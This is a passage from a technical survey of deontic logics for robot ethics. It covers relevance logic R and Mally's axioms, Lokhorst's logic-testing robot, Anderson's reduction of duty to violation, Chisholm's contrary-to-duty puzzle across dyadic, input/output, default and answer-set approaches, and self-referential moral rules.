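In R, a proof of A → B must use the assumption A on the way to B. One way to enforce this is to number the assumptions and to mark each line of a proof with the numbers it depends on. An attempt to prove A → (B → A) then fails:

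1. A (assumption 1).
2. B (assumption 2).
3. A (repeated from line 1, so it depends only on assumption 1).

Classical logic would now allow the conclusion B → A. R does not, because line 3 does not depend on assumption 2.

R does accept (A and B) → A, although B seems idle there too. The conjunction is a single premise, and the proof uses it. The drawback of treating it as a single premise is that, in R, A → (B → C) does not follow from (A and B) → C.

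R also rejects ¬A → (A → B), because its usual proof ends with the same invalid step as the proof of explosion.

Belnap proposed a test for relevance called variable sharing, which requires A and B to have at least one sentence letter in common whenever A → B is a theorem. Standefer (2026), in *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered*, notes that logicians often treat this as a necessary condition for calling a logic relevant. R passes the test. The two rejected laws satisfy it themselves, since A appears on both sides of each, but adding either to R would produce a failure in one step. The formula p → p is a theorem of R. If A → (B → A) were also a theorem, putting p → p for A would yield q → (p → p), whose halves share no letter. Similarly, ¬A → (A → B) would yield ¬(p → p) → q.

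The collapse needs these two laws. Both proofs use A → (B → A), one to get u → A from A and the other to get u → OA from OA. The second proof also uses ¬A → (A → B) to get A → ¬u from ¬A. Neither direction of the equivalence is provable in R. In *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, Lokhorst (2006) ruled out other proofs using MaGIC, a program that searches for models in which a set of axioms holds and a given formula fails.

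Relevance logic R removes vacuous commitment as well as the collapse, because a false condition is no longer enough to make a conditional duty true, and neither is a duty that holds anyway.

The drawback is that the robot can no longer argue by elimination. Suppose its code contains "the patient is in bed or in the bathroom", and a camera shows that she is not in bed. The robot cannot conclude in R that she is in the bathroom. A programmer can avoid the problem by storing the premise as a conditional, "if she is not in bed, she is in the bathroom", but then needs grounds for thinking that the two halves are really connected.

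### A robot that tests its own logic

Lokhorst (2011), in *Computational Meta-Ethics*, used this kind of checking in a design for a "meta-ethical robot", which examines the logic behind its own moral reasoning. He argued that a list of moral standards may be inconsistent or incomplete depending on the rules of inference used with it. The standards may therefore need to be examined by designers before deployment and by the robot afterwards.

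The design has nine modules. One holds Mally's axioms, seven hold one logic each, and the last is a monitor. The monitor combines Mally's axioms with one logic at a time, reading "if … then" as that logic reads it, and checks four formulas:

- T1, A → OA, and T2, OA → A (both unwanted): the two halves of the collapse.
- T3, O(A or B) → (OA or OB) (unwanted): the formula behind Menger's objection about duties to do one of two things.
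- D, OA → ¬O¬A (wanted): duties do not conflict.

Three of the logics are not relevance logics. S°T is a very weak logic of strict implication, Ł is Jan Łukasiewicz's logic with infinitely many truth values, and H is Arend Heyting's intuitionistic logic. The others are R and three systems that add axioms to it:

| Logic | Axioms added to R |
|---|---|
| RM | A → (A → A) |
| RM3 | (¬A and B) → (A → B), and also "A or (A → B)" |
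| KR | (A and ¬A) → B |

For each formula, the monitor runs a theorem prover, Prover9, alongside a program that looks for counterexamples, either Mace4 or MaGIC. It rejects a logic as soon as Prover9 proves an unwanted formula or a counterexample refutes D. It accepts a logic once it has refuted all three unwanted formulas and proved D. In the results, + means that the formula is provable and − that it is not:

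| Formula | S°T | Ł | H | R | RM | RM3 | KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: A → OA | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| T2: OA → A | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| T3: O(A or B) → (OA or OB) | + | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| D: OA → ¬O¬A | + | + | + | − | − | + | + |

Only KR gives the right answer in every row. R avoids the three unwanted formulas but does not prove D. RM fails on T3 because it proves that, of any two sentences, one implies the other. If A implies B, then "A or B" implies B, so a duty to do one of two things becomes a duty to do a particular one. RM3 contains RM, so it fails on T3 too. It also proves T2, because its extra axioms bring back many conditionals with unrelated halves.

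KR excludes conflicts of duty by way of its extra axiom, which is explosion. If OA and O¬A both held, so would O(A and ¬A). In KR a contradiction implies anything, including u → ¬u, so O(u → ¬u) would hold, and Mally's axiom III would turn this into u → O¬u. Axiom V denies that. (This proves ¬(OA and O¬A). D itself needs a longer proof.)

A logic with explosion, in which a contradiction implies every statement, is an odd choice for a robot that may face conflicting duties. In Chisholm's puzzle about Jones and the surgery, KR with Mally's axioms derives both a duty to tell the patient and a duty not to. D makes this conflict a contradiction, so every statement follows from the code, as it did in standard deontic logic (SDL). None of the four test formulas could reveal this problem.

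R with D added to Mally's five axioms would also have passed. With Mally's axioms, KR proves D but not T1, T2 or T3. Since KR includes everything in R, the enlarged R cannot prove T1, T2 or T3 either. Explosion also remains unprovable. If OA is read as A, and u as p → p, Mally's axioms and D become theorems of R, but explosion, which contains neither O nor u, is unchanged and is not a theorem of R. Lokhorst's robot could not find this solution because its design lets it change the logic but not the moral axioms.

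Lokhorst called the design a "proof of concept" and limited it to ideas available around 1930. Prover9 took several hours to prove T1 and T2 in Ł, and each proof ran to about a hundred lines. Refuting T3 in H required some human ingenuity. R and KR are also undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem, so the monitor might search forever. Lokhorst remarked that this would be fatal for a robot on the battlefield or in a hospital, though it did not happen with his four formulas.

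Lokhorst also suggested a test that KR would fail, which is whether a logic avoids "is-ought fallacies". He defined these as theorems of the form A → OB or A → ¬OB in which A and B contain neither O nor u. Of the seven logics, only R avoids such theorems when combined with Mally's axioms. KR, for example, has the theorem (A and ¬A) → OB, an instance of explosion. Lokhorst doubted that a computer would be clever enough to discover this advantage of R.

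R also weakens Prior's argument against a gap between facts and duties. One half of Prior's dilemma derives OB from "A or OB" and ¬A by elimination, which is invalid in R. Someone who reasons in R can therefore class "A or OB" as nonmoral without accepting that a moral conclusion follows from nonmoral premises.

### Anderson's reduction of duty to violation

Anderson reached a similar system by defining obligation instead of giving axioms for it. He defined "it ought to be that A" as "if not A, then V", where the constant V now stands for a violation, or "the bad thing". *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* traces the idea to Herbert Bohnert, who treated the command "do a" as short for "either you will do a or else s", where s is an unpleasant consequence. Mally's u was an earlier constant of the same kind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not use it to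 define obligation.

Everything depends on the "if". With the material conditional, ¬A → V is true whenever A is true or V is true:

| | V is false | V is true |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | OA is true | OA is true |
| A is false | OA is false | OA is true |

While V is false, OA has the same truth value as A, so A is obligatory exactly when it is true. When V is true, everything is obligatory. If the robot leaves the door unlocked and this counts as a violation, then the robot ought to burn the house down and also ought not to. Principle D would rule out this conflict, but it implies that V is always false, so A would always be obligatory exactly when it is true.

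Anderson's first version, from the 1950s, used strict implication. It defines OA as □(¬A → V), where □ means "necessarily", so A is obligatory when it holds in every possible world without a violation. The actual world may contain a violation, so a duty can go unfulfilled. A fact need not be a duty, because it may be false in some world without violations. D follows if a world without violations is possible, because V would be unavoidable if A and ¬A each necessarily led to it.

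Strict implication fails with Mally's axioms, as the first column of the results shows, but it succeeds here because this definition does not make Mally's axiom III true. A plain fact cannot move inside the □. Other faults remain. A conflict of duties would make V unavoidable, contradicting the assumption that V is avoidable, and explosion would follow. Every necessary truth is also obligatory, as in Kanger's closely related system. According to *Anderson’s restriction of deontic modalities to contingent propositions*, Anderson responded in 1956 by applying "ought" only to propositions that could be either true or false.

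In 1967 Anderson changed the conditional in his definition of obligation to relevant implication. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, gives the definition as OA = ¬A → V, where → is the implication of the logic R. With the material conditional, a true A made OA true by A → (¬A → V), which is a form of ¬A → (A → B), and a true V made OA true by V → (¬A → V), which is a form of A → (B → A). R rejects both laws, so a violation no longer makes everything obligatory. Logical truths are not automatically obligatory either, since the two sides of a formula such as ¬(p → p) → V share no letter.

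Anderson also wrote the definition as OA = e → A, where e is the negation of V and stands for "the good thing". He considered adding an "axiom of avoidance", ¬(e → ¬e), which yields D. If e implied both A and ¬A, then contraposing e → A would give ¬A → ¬e, so e would imply ¬e, which the axiom rules out. Lokhorst showed in 1999 that neither direction of the collapse is provable even with this axiom.

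Logicians then asked which principles about duty follow from Anderson's definition alone. Goble found a complete list in 2001, and Lokhorst shortened it in 2006 to two axioms on top of R:

- O(OA → A): obligations ought to be fulfilled.
- (A → B) → (OA → OB): if A implies B, a duty to do A implies a duty to do B.

Both follow from Mally's axioms, so Mally's principles over R imply everything about duty that Anderson's definition does, although the two men started from different ideas.

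By then, the constant e had many readings, including "what morality requires", "the law" and "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose". Lokhorst complained that most of them "sound like poetry rather than logic". He showed that e is equivalent to "every obligation is fulfilled" if the language can generalise over sentences. For any A, e and e → A together give A, so e implies that every obligation is fulfilled. Conversely, e is itself obligatory because e → e is a logical truth, so if every obligation is fulfilled, e is true.

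On this reading, V means that some obligation is unfulfilled, whether or not anyone is punished for it. One can also define e in terms of O and derive Anderson's definition as a theorem, so the reduction connects two moral notions without explaining duty in nonmoral terms.

### Facts that imply duties after all

Goble, McArthur and Mares objected to several consequences of Anderson's relevant system. One of them is A → OPA, which means that whatever is the case ought to be permitted. Lokhorst derives it in three steps:

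1. O(O¬A → ¬A) (obligations ought to be fulfilled, applied to ¬A).
2. O(A → PA) (by contraposition, since PA is short for ¬O¬A).
3. A → OPA (by the half of Mally's axiom III that takes O(A → B) to A → OB).

If a visitor steals the patient's medicine, it follows that the theft ought to be permitted. Each step of the proof uses its premise, so requiring relevance cannot block it. Contraposition also gives POA → A, so if it is permissible for the robot to have a duty to lock the door, the door is locked.

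These theorems fall outside Lokhorst's test for is-ought fallacies, which covers A → OB only when B does not contain O. R passes the test even though it derives a statement about what ought to be from any fact. The robot accepted KR, which contains R and so proves the same theorems.

One more plausible axiom would bring back half the collapse. Mally himself found it plausible that OA and OOA are equivalent. With Mally's axioms, R proves OOA → OA but not the converse. If a designer adds the converse together with D, the following chain results:

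1. OA → OOA (the new axiom).
2. OOA → POA (D, applied to OA).
3. POA → A (from the previous proof).

Together, D and the new axiom imply OA → A, which means nobody ever breaks a duty. KR already includes D, so adding the new axiom to it would be enough to get this result.

Mares (1992) and Goble (2001) proposed a repair that combines Anderson's two versions by defining OA as □(e → A), where → is relevant implication. In general, the four formulas that critics had singled out (A → OPA, the two halves of axiom III, and the principle that duties pass along any true implication) are then no longer derivable. A duty to do A brings a duty to do B only when A necessarily implies B. In the sick thief example, the link between jail and death is a fact about John's health, so his duty to go to jail does not give him a duty to die.

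The combined definition also avoids a fault of the purely strict one, which makes every necessary truth a duty. Deriving □(e → A) from □A would require the step from A to e → A, which R rejects. However, the designer can no longer use a single simple conditional and must specify which of the code's implications hold by necessity.

### Conflicting duties and principle D

Other logicians keep O as a basic operator and add axioms for it to a relevance logic. In 1999 Goble proposed four such systems over R, and Standefer has since argued for a different minimum, which he calls R.D when the base logic is R:

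| Principle | OR.1 | OR.2 | DR.1 | DR.2 | R.D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (OA and OB) → O(A and B) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| If A → B is a theorem, so is OA → OB | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Necessitation: if A is a theorem, so is OA | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| D: OA → ¬O¬A | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

None of these systems can collapse, because every principle in the table is a theorem or rule of SDL when the arrow is read as the material conditional, and SDL proves neither A → OA nor OA → A.

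Goble preferred the two systems without D, because people's duties can conflict and D rules this out. Because (A and ¬A) → B is not a theorem of R, a conflict does not lead to deontic explosion there. He therefore argued that a relevance logic makes it possible to give up D and accept that duties can conflict.

Standefer replies that the same feature of R makes it unnecessary to give up D. If a code in DR.2 contains both Op and O¬p, D yields ¬Op and the code is inconsistent, but most sentences remain unprovable and most things remain non-obligatory. He thinks D is worth keeping because it expresses the attractive idea that whatever is obligatory is permissible.

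Standefer is right that D does no logical damage, but a robot that acts on proofs of permissibility needs more than a nontrivial code. If the robot both ought to give a sedative and ought not to, D lets it prove from the first duty that giving the sedative is permissible, even though the second duty makes it forbidden. A robot following the procedure of Bringsjord and colleagues would find this proof and give the sedative. Without D, it could not prove that giving the sedative is permissible or that withholding it is, so it would refer the question to its human overseers. A designer who keeps D should therefore make the robot also look for a proof that the action is forbidden.

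The systems also differ on Chisholm's puzzle. In classical logic, the rule about telling the patient is redundant when written as s → Ot (if Jones performs the surgery, he ought to tell her). In Goble's systems, with the rule written the same way, all four statements in the story are consistent and none is redundant. With Mally's axioms, the conflict returns because axiom III turns s → Ot into O(s → t).

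Standefer instead keeps O(s → t) and weakens the base logic. In R, Os and O(s → t) imply Ot even without axiom K, because (A and (A → B)) → B is a theorem of R. It is not a theorem of the basic relevance logic B or of the stronger RW (R without contraction). The story in this form is also consistent over those logics without K. However, this approach gives up deontic detachment. A robot that ought to give an injection, and ought to record the injection if it gives it, could no longer infer that it ought to record it.

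In 1989, Richard Routley and Val Plumwood raised a related objection to "ought implies can", arguing that moral dilemmas are real and that the principle turns them into contradictions. Standefer replies that D already does this, and that the contradiction is tolerable in a relevance logic. If the code includes both the fact that the robot cannot lift a patient and a duty to lift that patient, "ought implies can" implies that the robot has no such duty. The original duty also stays in the code, so the robot's inability does not excuse it. The code is inconsistent about lifting but can still be informative about everything else.

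This answer depends on how "can" is defined. Models of relevance logics contain points that resemble possible worlds but may be incomplete or make contradictions true. If ◇A means that A holds anywhere in the model, then ◇A has the same truth value at every point. ◇A and ¬◇A are then never true together, so a contradiction about possibility implies every sentence. Standefer avoids this by giving each point its own range of possibilities. Duty needs the same treatment, because a model with one fixed set of ideal points makes (OA and ¬OA) → B valid. Each point therefore needs its own set.

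The relevance logic R does not avoid Ross's paradox. It accepts A → (A or B), so a duty to fetch the blanket still implies a duty to fetch it or burn it. *Relevant deontic logic* (1992) blocks this inference by defining a duty as something that a set of basic norms entails under a stricter notion of relevance.

R also retains contraposition, so a one-way principle can still support inferences in the reverse direction. Together with D, ask → O(help) implies O¬help → ¬ask, so if a doctor is forbidden to help a patient, it still follows that the patient has not asked. If the patient does ask, R at least prevents the resulting contradiction from implying unrelated obligations.

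## Deontic logics that treat norms as rules

In the relevance logic R, the sentence ask → O(help) has a contrapositive. Several deontic logics avoid this by treating norms less like sentences and more like rules of inference. A rule of inference lets us derive a conclusion from a condition, but it does not let us reject the condition when we reject the conclusion. The standard test for these logics is Chisholm's puzzle about what someone ought to do after neglecting a duty.

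### The contradiction line by line

Let s again be "Jones performs the surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he will". Standard deontic logic (SDL) turns the four sentences of the story into a contradiction in four more lines:

1. Os (he ought to perform the surgery).
2. O(s → t) (it ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells her so).
3. ¬s → O¬t (if he does not perform it, he ought not to tell her that he will).
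4. ¬s (he does not perform it).
5. Os → Ot (from line 2, by axiom K).
6. Ot (from lines 5 and 1).
7. O¬t (from lines 3 and 4).
8. ¬O¬t (from line 6, by principle D).

Deleting D removes line 8 but not the deontic explosion that Ot and O¬t cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* adds that the story does not seem to contain a dilemma. Rewriting the conditionals does not help either, because it makes a line redundant, while each sentence in the story adds something. Line 2 is redundant when written as s → Ot, as before, and line 3 follows from line 1 when written as O(¬s → ¬t).

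In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones listed requirements for a solution. The four formulas should be consistent, and none should follow from the others. The two conditional duties should have the same form. The solution should also let us derive what the agent ought to do now and record that he has violated a duty.

A solution should also avoid what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. In a version of the puzzle about a broken promise, many logics imply that you ought both to keep your promise and to apologise for not keeping it. For Jones, the corresponding conclusion is O(s and ¬t), a duty to perform the surgery without telling the patient, which line 2 rules out. Goble's relevance logics make the story consistent but still imply this conclusion, because they combine Os and O¬t into one duty. Replacing the material conditional with "if A were the case, B would be" has the same result.

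Attaching times to duties solves some versions of the puzzle, such as the one where Jones has to tell the patient before he operates. In other versions, the duties have no order in time. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling (Deontic) Modal Operators With the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicated Answer Set Programming*, repeat one by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. In their example, there ought to be no dogs, and if there are none, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs, and there are in fact dogs.

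### Duties relative to a condition

Dyadic deontic logic replaces OA with a two-place operator, O(B/A), which means that B is obligatory given A. The logic does not define this operator by combining a simpler "ought" with a conditional. An unconditional duty is written O(B/⊤), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds.

The usual semantics goes back to Bengt Hansson in 1969. It ranks situations from better to worse and makes O(B/A) true if B holds in all the best situations in which A holds. One ranking that fits Jones's story is:

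| Rank | Jones performs the surgery | Jones tells the patient he will |
|---|---|---|
| Best | yes | yes |
| Second | no | no |
| Worst | yes | no |
| Worst | no | yes |

He performs the surgery in the best situation, so O(s/⊤) is true. In the best situation where he performs it, he tells her, so O(t/s) is true. In the best situation where he does not perform it, he does not tell her, so O(¬t/¬s) is true. If one of the two situations without surgery is actual, ¬s is also true, so all four sentences are true. Each sentence is false under some other ranking that keeps the other three true, so none is redundant.

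In exchange, the logic gives up factual detachment, so it does not derive O(¬t/⊤) from O(¬t/¬s) and the fact ¬s. It still derives O(t/⊤), because Jones tells the patient in the best situation. A robot that takes its instructions from unconditional duties would conclude that Jones ought to announce a surgery that he is not going to perform. It could instead look up the duties relative to everything it knows, but then it needs a rule for deciding which facts to treat as given. If it treats a theft that it could still prevent as given, it will look only for the best situation in which the theft happens.

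Strengthening the condition, the step from O(B/A) to O(B/(A and C)), is also invalid in this logic. If it were valid, O(t/⊤) would imply O(t/¬s), which conflicts with O(¬t/¬s). The step remains valid when C is permitted given A, that is, when C holds in at least one of the best A-situations. For example, a duty to help a patient who asks still holds when she asks on a Tuesday, if at least one of the best situations in which she asks falls on a Tuesday.

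One-way principles fare better than they did in SDL, though not perfectly. O(help/ask) does not imply its converse, O(ask/help), because the best situations in which a patient gets help may include one where she has fainted and cannot ask. Nor does a false condition make a conditional duty true, unless the condition is impossible. But if a doctor has forbidden help, so that O(¬help/⊤) holds, it follows that the patient ought not to ask, a fault shared by the wide-scope reading of the rule. None of the best situations then contains help. If she asked in one of them, it would also be among the best situations in which she asks, so it would have to contain help. She therefore asks in none of them.

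Carmo and Jones's system restores a limited form of factual detachment. From O(B/A) it derives an "actual" duty to do B if, given what people have decided, A is fixed but B and ¬B are both possible. It derives an "ideal" duty to do B if A would be fixed whatever they decided, and B and ¬B are both possible when their decisions are set aside. Once the surgeon has decided not to operate, he has an actual duty not to tell the patient that he will. If he could have decided otherwise, he also has an ideal duty to operate and tell her. The two duties do not contradict each other because they use different operators.

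The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that only one of these duties can guide action, since Jones cannot fulfil both. If the actual duty is the one that guides him, he has escaped the duty to operate just by deciding not to, although he could still change his mind. The robot that avoided lifting a patient had to disable its arm before its duty lapsed, but in Carmo and Jones's system, a firm plan not to lift her would be enough to replace the actual duty.

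### Norms as ordered pairs

*Input/output logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2000) represents a norm as an ordered pair (a, x) instead of a formula in the logical language, where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires. A pair is neither true nor false, and connectives such as "not" and "if" do not apply to it, so it has no contrapositive.

A code is a set of such pairs, with facts as input and duties as output. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *The Input/Output Logic Framework*, start with the simplest version, in which x is in the output whenever the code contains (a, x) and a is in the input. The logical version, which its inventors call "simple-minded", also applies the pairs to whatever follows logically from the input, and adds to the output whatever follows from those duties.

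The care robot's rule becomes (ask, help), and the doctor's prohibition becomes (⊤, ¬help). The robot derives from these a duty not to help, but nothing about whether the patient has asked or ought to ask. This removes the backward inference that remained in R and, in a different form, in dyadic logic. Input also does not automatically become output. If a patient has fallen, the input includes "she has fallen", but no duty to fall results, so this logic avoids the collapse of duty and fact.

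Jones's story needs three pairs, (⊤, s), (s, t) and (¬s, ¬t), with ¬s as input. The proof rules of input/output logic work on pairs of formulas, as Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, explain, and two of those rules would bring the conflict back:

1. (⊤, s) (a norm of the code).
2. (s, t) (a norm of the code).
3. (⊤, t) (from lines 1 and 2, by reusing an output as an input).
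4. (¬s, t) (from line 3, by strengthening the condition).
5. (¬s, ¬t) (a norm of the code, in conflict with line 4).

The chain shows what the repairs have in common. Ranked dyadic logic accepts the counterpart of line 3 and rejects line 4. Simple-minded output allows strengthening but not reuse, so it rejects line 3. A third option is to remove norms from the code until the output is consistent with the input, which Makinson and van der Torre proposed in a later paper. The results for Jones are:

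| Operation | Duties before anything is known | Duties given ¬s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | s | s and ¬t |
| Reusable | s and t | everything |
| Reusable, with removal | s and t | ¬t |

Simple-minded output loses deontic detachment, since it does not derive in advance that Jones ought to inform the patient. It also produces the pragmatic oddity, as the last column shows. Removal avoids both problems but deletes (⊤, s) once Jones has failed to operate, so the output no longer shows that he violated a duty. To record the violation, one has to compare the output with the original code.

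The result also depends on how the programmer translates the second sentence. If the programmer writes it with wide scope, as (⊤, s → t), simple-minded output becomes inconsistent. With removal, the output would contain s → t and ¬t, which together imply ¬s, so Jones would have a duty not to perform the surgery he has neglected.

Taking norms out of the language has another drawback. A pair is not a formula, so it cannot occur inside another pair. The notation therefore cannot express the principle that obligations ought to be fulfilled, O(OA → A), or a rule to obey every rule of the code. Ross's paradox also remains, because the output includes everything that follows from it.

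### Norms with built-in exceptions

Some norms have exceptions. In Plato's *Republic*, one ought to return what one has borrowed, unless it is a weapon and the friend who lent it has since gone mad. Default logic was designed for generalisations with exceptions, such as "dogs bark", which does not hold for Basenjis. Its rules permit a conclusion as long as nothing on a list of exceptions can be proved.

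*A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) applies such rules to norms. Each norm has a condition, a conclusion and a set of constraints. Each line of a derivation lists what the assumptions, together with the conclusions of the norms used so far, must and must not imply. If a line violates these requirements, the derivation is a "paraproof" and establishes nothing.

In their version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she does not review it, she ought not to submit it. The conclusions of all three norms must be consistent with the facts. For Jones, the same approach gives a duty to operate when the derivation assumes no facts. When it assumes that he does not operate, it gives a duty not to tell the patient that he will. Combining these duties into O(s and ¬t) yields only a paraproof,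 because s contradicts the facts.

As in input/output logic with removal, the duty to operate can no longer be derived once the facts include its violation. But Piazza and Sabatini apply this constraint only to selected norms. In their parking fine example, the norm against double-parking is not constrained this way, because the fine depends on both the offence and a continuing duty not to commit it. If the norm about Jones's surgery also lacked the constraint, the violation would be recorded, but the pragmatic oddity would return. The designer therefore has to decide for each norm whether it should still apply after it is violated.

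The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to an earlier proposal of this kind by Daniel Bonevac. In his system, the duty to keep a promise implies a duty not to apologise, which gives way when the promise is broken, just as a norm gives way to an exception. But a person who breaks a promise has violated a duty, whereas someone who withholds a weapon from a madman has not. In Piazza and Sabatini's system, the conclusion cannot be drawn in either case, but their lists can in principle be used to tell the cases apart, because a violation and an exception breach different constraints.

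Their system also distinguishes two readings of "if Jones performs the surgery, he ought to tell the patient". If the condition is factual, as in the budget example, the norm applies only once he performs the surgery, whereas a deontic condition makes it apply as soon as he ought to perform it. The designer must therefore choose between factual and deontic detachment for each norm.

In this logic, a norm that holds under one condition need not hold under a more specific one, which is correct when exceptions are possible. For example, a norm against killing a dog does not apply to a dog that is attacking a child. Piazza and Sabatini handle such exceptions by adding the more specific condition to the general norm as a constraint. A programmer would have to compare all the norms in a code to add these constraints, since they leave a logic with explicit priorities for future work.

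The logic is also "credulous", meaning that it accepts a conclusion if at least one consistent way of applying the norms supports it. If two norms conflict, the robot can prove each duty separately but not both together. Every duty also yields a permission, so in a conflict over a sedative the robot can prove a forbidden action permissible, as it could in relevance logics with principle D.

### Programs and the rule "p if not p"

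Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a rule such as "help if ask" supports help when ask is established. The rule works in only one direction, so establishing that help is not given does not establish that the patient did not ask. Answer set programming has two kinds of negation. "Not p" means the program does not establish p, while "−p" means it establishes that p is false.

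A program's answer sets, also called stable models, are the sets of statements that it supports. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) define a set S as an answer set if it satisfies all the rules whose conditions hold in S and no smaller set contained in S satisfies those same rules.

By this definition, the one-line program "p if not p" has no stable model:

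- Suppose that S does not contain p. Then the condition "not p" holds, so the rule requires p, which S lacks.
- Suppose that S contains p. Then "not p" fails and the rule drops out. No rules remain, so S without p satisfies them too, and S is not minimal.

In classical logic, ¬p → p is equivalent to p, but the program has no solution in which p is true, because p would need support from something other than its own absence.

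Gupta and colleagues represent the obligation Op as a global constraint, written ":- not p", which rejects every candidate that does not contain p. With a new symbol c, the constraint can be rewritten as "c if not p and not c", a guarded version of "c if not c". If p is established, the condition fails and the rule does nothing. If p is not established, the rule reduces to "c if not c", which has no stable model. Gupta and colleagues also describe such constraints as a special case of these loops.

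An obligation in this form therefore cannot coexist with its own violation. Suppose the robot's program requires the front door to be locked, and nothing establishes that it is. The program then has no answer set, so it no longer describes the medicine schedule or anything else. On the cautious reading of such programs, a statement follows if it is in every answer set. When there are no answer sets, every statement follows, as it does from a contradiction in classical logic.

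Gupta and colleagues avoid this by letting the violation switch off the constraint. With s and t in place of their "go" and "tell", their program for Chisholm's puzzle is:

| Line | Program | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `-s :- not s, not -s.` | Jones operates, unless something else establishes that he does not |
| 2 | `:- s, not t.` | Reject any case where he operates and t is not established |
| 3 | `:- -s, not -t.` | Reject any case where he does not operate and −t is not established |
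| 4 | `-s.` | He does not operate |

Line 1 is another loop of the form "p if not p", with −s as p. Line 4 supplies −s independently, so line 1 has no effect. The four lines alone still have no answer set, because line 3 now requires −t and no rule supplies it. Gupta and colleagues therefore declare s, −s, t and −t to be "abducible", meaning the program may assume them or not. The program then gives the expected result, in which Jones does not operate and does not tell.

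This remedy weakens the original duty more than they acknowledge. They report that lines 1 to 3, with these assumptions allowed, admit two cases, one in which Jones operates and tells and one in which he does neither. Assuming −s is therefore enough to cancel the duty to operate, even when no fact establishes that he will not. Line 1 excludes only cases that leave it open whether he operates. A robot choosing among the admitted cases would have no reason to prefer surgery.

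The translation also erases distinctions that mattered for the other logics. Gupta and colleagues turn O(A → B) and A → OB into the same constraint, which equates wide and narrow scope, as Mally's third axiom did. They also argue that necessitation holds because any p in an answer set satisfies the constraint ":- not p". But necessitation applies only to theorems, and the formula they check is p → Op, the half of the collapse that turns facts into duties. The consequences are less severe than in Mally's system because constraints reject cases without adding conclusions. For the same reason, the program never derives that Jones ought to do anything and only lists the cases that remain.

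They criticize another encoding, by Pedro Cabalar and colleagues, for accepting a cottage by the sea without a fence. The example's rule is that such a cottage must have a fence, and they think a cottage without one should be impossible. This criticism points to the same limitation, because a code for robots has to be able to describe a missing fence as a violated duty.

### Penalties for missing duties

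Hatschka and colleagues keep "obligatory", "forbidden" and "done" as separate predicates, so their programs can derive duties. They use weak constraints, which penalize a candidate answer set rather than reject it. The solver selects the answer sets with the lowest penalties, and a penalty at a higher level outweighs any number of penalties at a lower level.

Their general scheme can be applied to Jones with three penalties at the same level. An answer set incurs the first if operating is not obligatory, the second if he operates and telling is not obligatory, and the third if he does not operate and telling is not forbidden. While his choice is open, the answer set with the lowest total penalty is one in which he ought to operate, does so, and tells the patient. Unlike the constraints of Gupta and colleagues, these penalties give him a reason to operate.

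Once the program contains the fact that he does not operate, the best answer set forbids telling. That set omits the duty to operate, because a fixed core of rules excludes any set in which an action is obligatory and not done. The violated duty is represented only by a penalty that every answer set incurs. Deontic detachment also fails in this case, since the duty to tell depends on his actually operating.

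The programmer can rank conflicting duties by assigning them levels; the logic does not determine the ranking. In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child has the higher level, so the solver selects it and incurs the penalty for missing dinner.

Hatschka and colleagues also tested the scheme on an agent that had learned to play versions of Pac-Man with added "ethical" rules, using the program to filter out moves that broke them. They report that it performed comparably to related systems, with ethically preferable results. The test shows that a solver can apply such norms during a game, but a game has far fewer and clearer norms than a hospital.

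### Automating the other logics

Input/output logic does not fit ordinary theorem provers directly, because its norms are not formulas. Steen (2020) gives procedures that take a set of norms and a situation and decide whether something is obligatory under the output operations. He proves them correct and describes a proof-of-concept implementation for propositional logic. The procedures also work when conditions and duties are written in other classical logics, such as first-order logic.

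LogiKEy, a more general framework by Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, translates deontic logics into classical higher-order logic, which can generalise over properties and propositions as well as things. Existing higher-order provers and model finders can then work with the translated logics, including SDL and Carmo and Jones's dyadic system. A designer can enter Chisholm's four sentences, search for a contradiction or a model, and repeat the test in another logic without building a new prover.

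Higher-order logic is undecidable, as R is, so a proof search may never end. This matters less for a designer comparing codes than for a robot in operation.

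## Moral principles that speak about themselves

Norms written as ordered pairs cannot refer to the moral code they belong to. Richer languages allow principles that refer to themselves, but such a principle can make its code contradictory. Even in a consistent code, it can be self-defeating, meaning that acting on it prevents the agent from achieving its aim.

### Four kinds of self-reference

| The principle refers to | Example | What can go wrong |
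|---|---|---|
| Itself, by name | "Log every use of this rule" | Self-defeat, or a contradiction with other wordings |
| All the rules of its code | "Every rule of this code has an exception" | Contradiction |
| What would happen if everyone adopted it | "I will make a false promise to get money" | Self-defeat |
| The agent applying it | "I ought to help if I am the nearest" | Neither, unless the program confuses one agent with another |

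A rule that tells a robot to log every use of that rule is consistent, but the robot will never finish logging, because each log entry is another use of the rule and needs its own entry. Other rules that refer to themselves, such as "do not obey this rule", can lead to contradictions.

The rule "every rule has an exception" is self-refuting. An exception to it would be a rule without exceptions. If the rule is true, no such rule exists, so it has no exceptions itself and is therefore false. Any code that contains it is inconsistent. Deleting it removes the inconsistency, because its negation, "some rule has no exceptions", is harmless. By contrast, "obey every rule of this code" adds no requirements beyond those of the other rules.

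A rule containing "I" refers to an agent, not to a sentence, so it gives different robots different duties. A contradiction can arise if the program does not record which robot each "I" refers to. For example, one robot might store "I am on the ward" in a shared database while another stores "I am not on the ward".

### Kant's test as a logic

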